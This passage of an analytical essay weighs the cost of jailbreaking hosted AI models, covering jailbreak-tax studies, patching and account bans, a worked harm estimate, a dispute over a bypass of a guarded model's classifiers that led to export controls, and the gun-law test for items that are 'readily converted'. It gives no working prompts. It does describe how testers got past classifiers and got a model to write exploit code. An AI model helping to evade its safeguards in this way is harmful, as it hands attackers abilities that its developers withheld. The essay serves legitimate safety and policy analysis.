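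FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If one exists, finding it with FAR.AI's method would probably cost more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its software. The test also left out some stronger kinds of attack, so another method could be much cheaper. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the seven hours AISI's experts spent on an earlier model would cost $1,400.

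An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 cost $24, so strong safeguards on other models do little to stop a hacking project that Grok is capable enough to help with. Strong safeguards matter more for abilities that only well-guarded models have. AISI says guarding the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before attackers get cheap access to a new ability.

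Newer figures come from Gray Swan, which runs public jailbreaking competitions and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put this chance at 5.7% for chemical weapons requests to Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 95% chance of at least one success with Gemini and a 51% chance with Astra. If the provider banned the account after ten attempts, the chances would fall to 44% and 13%. A successful attempt may get an answer to only one request, so these rates don't show the cost of a universal jailbreak.

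### How much ability a jailbreak costs

A jailbroken model may answer a question worse than it would have without safeguards. This is difficult to measure with harmful questions, because few people can grade the answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used questions with known answers, including multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and maths problems from primary school to competition level. They made three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse these questions, then applied up to eight types of jailbreak and checked the answers.

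They also tested the refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had, by rewriting maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. To make sure that the strange wording wasn't causing the errors, they wrote another version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form. They defined the loss, which they call the *jailbreak tax*, as follows:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

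Nikolić and colleagues measured accuracy only on questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect the result. The 70-billion-weight Llama normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. One jailbreak removed 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%, while others removed almost none. The largest loss in the study was 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%, although some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time. They found no clear link between the loss of accuracy and a jailbreak's success rate, model size or problem difficulty.

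Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The weaker models probably lost more partly because they often couldn't understand the more convoluted jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues found a different pattern for model size, but the two teams used different models and mostly different attacks.

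The averages probably overstate how much performance a capable attacker would lose, since they would pick the least damaging jailbreak that works. The strongest jailbreak that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded Anthropic's classifier at least 92% of the time on each of the three models the classifier protected.

Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test of agent work. They might therefore be larger on a long project than on these question sets. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on the loss in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. That seems sensible, since the loss shrank as the models improved.

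### Patches, bans and copies

A jailbroken hosted model can be almost as capable as an open-weight copy that doesn't refuse requests, but its provider can still ban the account and patch the jailbreak.

Patches work best against exact copies of known jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected providers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. The adapted versions often worked, so a patch may stop a particular prompt without fixing the underlying weakness. Some developers don't block even exact copies. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

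An attacker may also need a new jailbreak for each request. If a project needs answers to 100 requests and each narrow jailbreak takes ten minutes, the attacker would spend about 17 hours, more than the seven hours AISI's experts spent on a universal jailbreak. But if the provider patches the universal jailbreak after 20 answers, the attacker has to at least repair it, and may have to find another.

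Publishing a jailbreak lets everyone copy it, but it also shows the provider what to patch. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak for months has a reason to keep it secret, so fewer people can use it. A person who publishes stripped weights doesn't face this trade-off, because the copies keep working. The time spent searching for a jailbreak is therefore only part of what makes it serious. A severity scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also covers scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

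### From testers' hours to yearly harm

The safety case that Clymer and colleagues propose combines these obstacles into one estimate. In their formula from the first section, yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success. The testers' results enter through this equation:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number per day the attacker would make without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the total time spent evading safeguards to get those answers. With safeguards, the attacker takes *E(r)* longer to reach the same chance of success.

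All the numbers in the following example are invented. Novices make ten attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Each day of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.1 points with an unguarded assistant that answers three requests a day. Testers need 30 days to find a first jailbreak. After that, every three answers cost them another day, because they have to repair the jailbreak after patches and replace banned accounts. So:

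E(r) = 30 + r/3 days

A novice who needs 90 answers would get them in 30 days without safeguards and in 90 days with safeguards. Novices who give up after 30 days never get a working jailbreak, so in this example their chance of success is the same as if they had worked without AI.

| Days before giving up | Share of attackers | No AI | Unguarded AI | Guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.3% |
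| 90 | 30% | 0.9% | 9% | 3% |
| 180 | 20% | 1.8% | 18% | 7.5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.78% | 7.8% | 2.55% |
| Expected yearly harm | | $78 million | $780 million | $255 million |

The last step is to subtract the harm expected without AI. The unguarded assistant adds $702 million in harm a year and the guarded one adds $177 million, so the safeguards prevent about three quarters of the added harm. If the developer had set a limit of $100 million, it would have to improve the safeguards or restrict access before release.

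### What moves the estimate

Doubling the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles every dollar figure but doesn't change the share of harm that the safeguards prevent. Changes in evasion time and attackers' patience affect both the dollar figures and that share.

| Change to the invented example | Yearly harm the guarded assistant adds |
|---|---|
| None | $177 million |
| Attackers copy a public jailbreak, but patches and bans continue | $312 million |
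| The search still takes 30 days, but patches and bans stop | $417 million |
| Attackers copy a public jailbreak, and there are no patches or bans | $702 million |
| The share who persist for 180 days rises from 20% to 40%, and the share who stop at 30 days falls to 30% | $291 million |

In this example, patches and bans prevent more harm than the difficulty of finding the first jailbreak, but the initial search is the bigger obstacle for attackers who give up before day 60. Published search times are therefore most informative about short projects, while the speed of the provider's response matters more for long ones.

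Attackers' patience is probably the least certain input. The most patient fifth of attackers account for $114 million of the $177 million. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to estimate how many attackers are that patient, because nobody can reliably survey people planning mass harm.

How long patching delays an attacker is easier to test, but a simple test would underestimate it. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next daily update. A real novice would use it on a few requests, spend the rest of the day on other work, and perhaps find it patched the next morning. In the safety case, the developer therefore patches after a tester gets three answers or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give variations of a successful one to several testers and see how each copes with the patches.

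### Whether testers resemble attackers

Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for. The developer hires people with a record of doing this, pays bonuses for success and replaces those who do badly. It avoids testers who own shares in the company, since they could lose money if their results delayed a release. Testers can also start with the easiest requests, and they learn how good each answer is. A novice has to make requests in the order the project needs them and may not notice a wrong answer for weeks. The test therefore probably overstates the danger from a single novice.

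Testing could still understate the danger from a large number of novices, because only one of them has to find a universal jailbreak and publish it. Suppose each of 50 testers has a 1% chance of finding one in a month, and each of 5,000 outsiders has a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 39% for the testers and 99% for the outsiders. Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the tests after release, offering the public rewards for finding jailbreaks, and letting testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. This should catch most jailbreaks that people share or sell, but not those that people keep private.

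The data have other weaknesses. In the tests of Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers themselves reported how long their jailbreaks took to develop. A jailbreak counted as successful on a request if the answer scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. That standard is looser than the one used by Clymer and colleagues, who require near-identical answers. Testers also can't break the law to get new accounts, so the developer has to ask experts how much time a criminal would save by doing so.

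The restriction to novices is a more serious problem. A professional team could be as skilled as AISI's experts and work for much longer, and Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved. If the first jailbreak took such a team one working day instead of 30 days, the harm in the example would rise from $177 million to $307 million. It would be higher still if patches and bans slowed professionals less than novices, or if professionals did more damage when they succeeded.

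## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 the US government responded to a single jailbreak by barring foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a leading hosted model, and within hours nobody could use it. The government's case is an unusually pure example of the argument from cheap conversion, because the original system and the converted system it feared had the same weights.

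### The launch

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview since April. Fable 5's classifiers check for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests.

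Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The 5% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about hacking or viruses, so a security researcher would have triggered the classifiers far more often.

The launch evidence on jailbreaks was mostly good. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, without producing a universal jailbreak. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reports from Anthropic's model card that AISI had a jailbreak for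 single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

AISI's few days of testing probably deserve more weight than the 1,000 hours, because its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested up to December 2025. Anthropic wrote at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. To help catch them, it began storing all traffic to the two models for 30 days.

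### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, bypassed the classifiers and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

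Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute. His log, published in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, shows the first failure at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss could not have been switched off for everyone by a letter.

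On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

A persistent attacker could still get through, since 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success. But the blocked requests would be easy to notice in the stored traffic, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 1% figure covers one technique and doesn't indicate how the classifier would handle a new one.

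### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order on social media. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," he wrote. The strongest version of his argument runs as follows:

1. Mythos is too dangerous for general release.
2. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so only the safeguards separate them.
3. A credible tester has got past the safeguards.
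4. Until Anthropic repairs them, it can't rule out that other people will turn Fable into Mythos.

Anthropic itself supplied the first premise. Besides restricting Mythos Preview, it wrote at the June launch that Fable 5's abilities, without safeguards, "could be misused to cause serious damage". It also said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. A more vivid example came out the day before the order. The post *The Once and Future Fable 4* relays a report in The Economist, in which Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an exercise. This is a third-hand account, and the post warns against getting carried away, since the agency also employs people full-time to break into such systems.

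Nobody disputes the second premise, and it makes the government's case stronger than most uses of the argument. A weak model with good scaffolding may still be less capable than a strong one, but Fable 5 without its classifiers is as capable as Mythos 5 because they are the same model. Bypassing the classifiers completely might barely reduce that capability, since the best jailbreaks of Anthropic's earlier models reduced theirs very little.

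Sacks based the third premise on the word of a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, in a post that ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks found it hard to understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could call a way of operating it "not serious".

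The conclusion requires only that Anthropic couldn't rule out, three days after launch and with the model available to hundreds of millions of people, that someone had already turned Fable into Mythos. Even *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which opposes the controls, accepts that failed guardrails on such a model could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure. Taking the model offline for a few weeks might seem a small sacrifice to prevent that.

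### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which describes the jailbreak as narrow and says the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 had identified a few minor flaws that were already known.

By June 30 Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

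Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt all frontier model releases. There is good evidence for this. Hayum mentions that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was still on sale in June. But the government could have defended a narrower rule, under which it withdraws a model only if a bypass exposes abilities that no other public model has. That rule would apply to very few models at any one time, but Fable 5 could have been one of them, so Anthropic still needed to show that this bypass exposed no such abilities.

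In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer contrasts controls based on what a model adds to an adversary's existing options with controls based on what it can do, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 matters only under the first approach, the marginal-risk standard. Hoefer thinks there is also a serious case for the second, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act after it has spread. That worry applies more to open weights than to Fable 5, which Anthropic could withdraw in an evening. But Anthropic couldn't withdraw answers that users had already received, and a few important software flaws might be enough for an attack.

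About 100 security professionals went further in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly argued in an essay that better scaffolding gives other models comparable abilities (summarised in Berkman Klein Center (2026), *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*). A later hacking test by the consultancy Booz Allen supported this, as only Mythos finished the test until a cheap scaffold closed the gap (Constantin (2026), *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*).

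This defence is awkward for Anthropic to borrow. If Mythos 5 is nothing special, Fable 5 is safe with or without its classifiers, and Anthropic had little reason to sell two versions. Anthropic's own position was that Mythos is exceptional and the classifiers work. That position depends much more than the borrowed defence does on how far Amazon's researchers got.

### Who vouches for the facts

Most of what the public knows about the bypass comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

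| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model | Anthropic and Sacks | Neither side disputes it |
| Amazon tested code with known or planted flaws | Katie Moussouris | She is an outsider and read the report |
| Weaker models matched Fable 5's results | Anthropic | The open letter's signatories agree in general terms, without having read the report |
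| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Sacks | Fable 5 did stay online until the order, which fits his account but doesn't prove it |
| The bypass made a cyberweapon usable | Sacks, who says the tester also thought it serious | No public evidence |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts | Anthropic | CAISI tested the safeguards, but its view is public only in Anthropic's words |

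Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI would be the best source for that judgment, and its confirmation would be striking because it is part of the department that issued the order. Even then, it would be unclear whether the safeguards were strong enough for this model.

Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She is an outsider, but Anthropic chose her, giving her Amazon's report privately and asking for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then took several manual steps to turn the model's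 output into test scripts. She considers this ordinary defensive work and doesn't think it should be called a bypass.

She also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks wrong, at least for the exact technique, because Anthropic had a classifier against it in under three weeks. The second was more accurate, given the extra false alarms. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

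### Whether the bypass reached Mythos's abilities

If Anthropic's comparison is correct, Amazon's results did not require Mythos. But the tasks were too easy to show what the bypass could produce on harder ones. Suppose Mythos and Haiku both find all ten flaws in a simple test, but on ten difficult flaws Mythos finds six and Haiku none. The simple test would give the same result whether the bypass unlocked all of Mythos's skill at finding flaws or only a fraction of it. Publicly known flaws are an especially weak test, since they may have appeared in a model's training data.

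There is some reason to worry about the harder case, because a request to examine code can look the same whether the flaw is obvious or one that only a top expert would find. Anthropic says it wants to block only "high-uplift" searches, for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and its classifiers can also screen the answers. But a classifier would still have to judge how hard a flaw is to find, which seems considerably more difficult than recognising a request for ransomware.

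Anthropic or CAISI could have answered much of this with a fairly simple experiment, by trying Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with code containing flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. If Fable 5 found them, the government would have been right about at least one important ability. Anthropic's account of its tests includes only the flaws in Amazon's report.

An attacker with full access to Mythos's skill at finding flaws would still lack some of Mythos's other abilities. Kahn points out that the bypass, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into whole attacks on its own. If an attack has five stages, and an attacker succeeds at each 90% of the time with Mythos and 50% of the time with other tools, the chance of completing the attack is about 3% without Mythos, 6% with Mythos's help at one stage, and 59% with Mythos throughout. The near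 doubling from 3% to 6% is worth preventing, but 6% is about a tenth of the 59% that Sacks's slogan implies.

Anthropic's description of the bypass also deserves some scepticism. It wrote that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's own list of risky uses, published after Fable 5's return, classes exploit development as a "high-risk dual use" that the classifiers should block. The bypass therefore seems to have allowed slightly more than routine work, though nothing beyond what Haiku 4.5 could do.

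### What one failure says about the others

The government's remaining argument is that one hole in the safeguards suggests others. Anthropic replies that it set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a *safety margin* around the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets a request in the margin past a classifier may still be far from getting help with a serious attack.

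According to Anthropic, other public models would find the same flaws without any bypass. Because of the margin, an answer that a model with looser rules would give normally counts as a jailbreak when it comes from Fable 5. A government that recalls models for having jailbreaks, without considering what those jailbreaks produce, gives developers a reason to block less.

How much the bypass should have worried people depends on how often minor bypasses also turn up in models with no serious weakness. Suppose an official thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that attackers could find a serious jailbreak within a month. Suppose also that if they could, a minor bypass would turn up in the first few days 90% of the time.

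| Chance of an early minor bypass in a model with no serious weakness | Chance of a serious weakness after Amazon's report |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but the first row is probably closest to the truth for a popular model with a wide safety margin. Thousands of people were trying to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic says narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry. In that case, the report should have changed the official's mind very little.

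AISI's work was much better evidence for the government than Amazon's report. It concerned a broad jailbreak, it had already reached longer agent tasks, and Anthropic had disclosed it before the order. An official arguing that Fable could soon become Mythos would have done better to cite the model card. That would also have changed the remedy, because a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique might not stop AISI's.

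### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it was working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

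- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target and task it works on. A technique that finds only one flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months or that a trusted tester keeps secret gets none.

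If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets the level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

The table shows ratings on the scale for Amazon's bypass and, for comparison, a hypothetical universal jailbreak of Fable 5 that a trusted tester has finished and kept secret. The ratings are rough judgements based on the public evidence.

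| Axis | Amazon's bypass | Secret universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None shown, since weaker models matched the results | High, if it yields Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | Low to medium: several flaws but few kinds of task | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium: simple to use, with manual work afterwards | Depends on the method |
| Discoverability | High, once the press had described it | Low |

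Amazon's bypass therefore rates CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. An assessor who suspected that it would also find difficult flaws could give it a low score for capability gain, and the other three axes would then count. The bypass might then rate low or medium because the technique was easy to learn. So the rating depends mainly on the experiment with harder code that Anthropic hasn't reported.

The scale measures marginal risk, as one of Anthropic's examples shows. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else did would have been serious. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That scoring makes sense for a single finding, but it brings back the problem of small additions. As ordinary models improve, jailbreaks that once counted as severe will drop to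 zero while attackers become more capable.

Hayum proposes a similar test with axes for universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion. Depth is the useful addition because it separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or an agentic task. Most serious hacking involves agentic tasks, so a shallow jailbreak of Fable is a poor substitute for access to Mythos, even if it works on every topic. Hayum also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment. That seems wise, because a developer whose product is at stake has an interest in a score of zero.

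### Whether access is an export

The order was the first use of US export controls on an AI model. The Commerce Department sent it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect without public consultation. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible.

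The difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under Commerce's own 2016 rule, potential access to technology isn't a release of it, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

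Commerce could answer that access leads to possession because a rival can distil a model from enough of its answers, which is another argument from cheap conversion. The essay compares this with *object code*, the form in which companies distribute software, which computers run but people can hardly read. An expert can, with effort, work back from object code to the original source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If distributing object code doesn't count as releasing source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 count as releasing its weights.

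Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some of the model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. That would fit the government's worry much better, but it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the classifiers didn't work, so the legal question depends on the disputed bypass.

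He also mentions that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it. A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis. But it would not have restricted ordinary users, and it would have shut out some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including people needed to repair the safeguards. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

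### The same split in later versions

Anthropic kept the arrangement but adjusted the safeguards. In August it reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again share identical weights. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's own figures show how much the classifiers reduce performance: Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding benchmark because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

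paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. The attackers had got past the safeguards, but a weaker model was doing the work. In the terms of the first section's ratio, that caps *k*, the share of harmful ability the attacker keeps, at whatever the fallback model can do. The protection will shrink if Anthropic later uses a much stronger model as the fallback.

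The two names still refer to one model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that Anthropic has recently expanded.

Those programmes create a route to Mythos that needs no jailbreak. An attacker could lie on an application or steal an approved customer's account, and the model would then help at full ability. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials acted in June partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the government never raised this. A conversion is only as hard as its easiest route, so better classifiers on Fable do little against an attacker who can get approved for Mythos.

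## How laws treat things that can be converted

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 under export rules that contain no test for when a guarded AI model should count as an unguarded one. American gun law has had a test for a similar problem since 1968. It treats some objects as firearms because people can easily convert them into firearms, and courts have had to decide how easy the conversion must be. The same question arises under AI rules, most of which use a numerical threshold.

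### Guns in kit form

The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. Companies that make or sell firearms need a federal licence and have to keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each gun with a serial number. A law that imposes only these duties can treat an unfinished gun like a finished one without assuming the two are equally likely to hurt someone.

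More recently, companies began selling kits of parts that people assemble into working guns at home. Some sellers argued that they needed no licence because a kit isn't a firearm, and they did no background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule covering kits that buyers could readily complete. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, arguing that the Act never covers a kit, however close it is to a working gun.

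The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Its main example was Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos.

Justice Neil Gorsuch first argues that the kit is a weapon, because people often use the name of a man-made object for an unfinished one if its purpose is obvious. An author may call her manuscript a novel, and a shopper may call an IKEA table a table while it is still in the box. The kit's purpose was just as obvious, in part from its name.

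Gorsuch then asked whether a buyer can readily convert the kit. The Act doesn't define "readily", but it lists starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events, as weapons. Someone with no special knowledge can convert a starter gun to fire bullets in under an hour with an ordinary power tool. Gorsuch reasoned that Congress must have considered this a ready conversion, and that converting the kit took no more time, effort, expertise or equipment.

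The justices compared one conversion with another that Congress had already classified, so they didn't have to set a limit on how many minutes a conversion could take. Gorsuch admitted that this reasoning has limits and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. Some kits are so incomplete or hard to assemble that the Act doesn't cover them, and he left the question of which ones to later cases.

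Requiring the object to be a weapon keeps the test from covering nearly everything. The Act doesn't cover an industrial tool that fires a projectile with an explosive, and ATF accepts that it can't regulate triggers or barrels sold alone. Gun law avoids the problem of the textbook and the rented computer because easy conversion matters only once an object is recognisably a weapon. A general-purpose language model is not recognisably a weapon, so an AI law needs another way to specify which conversions it covers.

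### Eight factors and no threshold

ATF's rule (Federal Register, 2022) defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", but not necessarily as quick or easy as possible. It lists eight factors, which the table applies to removing an open-weight model's refusals.

| Factor | What ATF considers | Removing a model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the process takes | Minutes for a small model |
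| Ease | How difficult it is | Easy with a ready-made tool |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skills it requires | Little, except for the largest models |
| Equipment | What tools it requires | An ordinary computer or rented processors |
| Parts availability | Whether it needs more parts, and how easily people can get them | The weights and tools are free to download |
| Expense | How much it costs | From almost nothing to a few thousand dollars |
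| Scope | How much of the object has to change | A small adjustment to the weights |
| Feasibility | Whether the process would damage the object or make it malfunction | Little loss on short questions, less certain on long tasks |

A small open-weight model meets the test on almost every factor. Feasibility is especially useful because it corresponds to the share of ability that survives conversion, which arguments about cheap conversion often ignore. But the factors leave out how many people want to convert the model, whether anyone would catch them, and what else they could use. These all affect risk, and a seller can't determine them by examining its product.

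In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the rule's provisions on kits and unfinished parts were unconstitutionally vague and also violated the right to bear arms. Josh C explains in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that ATF could consider factors beyond the rule's eight factors, and that the rule set no threshold for weighing them. O'Connor wrote that the test amounted to "guesswork and intuition". If one kit took 20 minutes but needed a $3,000 machine, and another took six hours with a hand drill, a seller couldn't tell from the rule which of them, if either, a buyer could "readily" complete.

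His order protects only members of a gun-rights group and the company Defense Distributed, for four of its products. It leaves the Supreme Court's reading of the Act in place, because the justices had not considered the constitutional questions. The rule may change anyway, since ATF had said it planned to act on it, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026) both sides filed in the original case in April.

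O'Connor's objection is a serious one for anyone writing a similar test for AI. A list of factors can cover most of what makes a conversion easy, but people who release models need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. A numerical threshold lets them check this, as long as it measures the right thing.

### Breakout time

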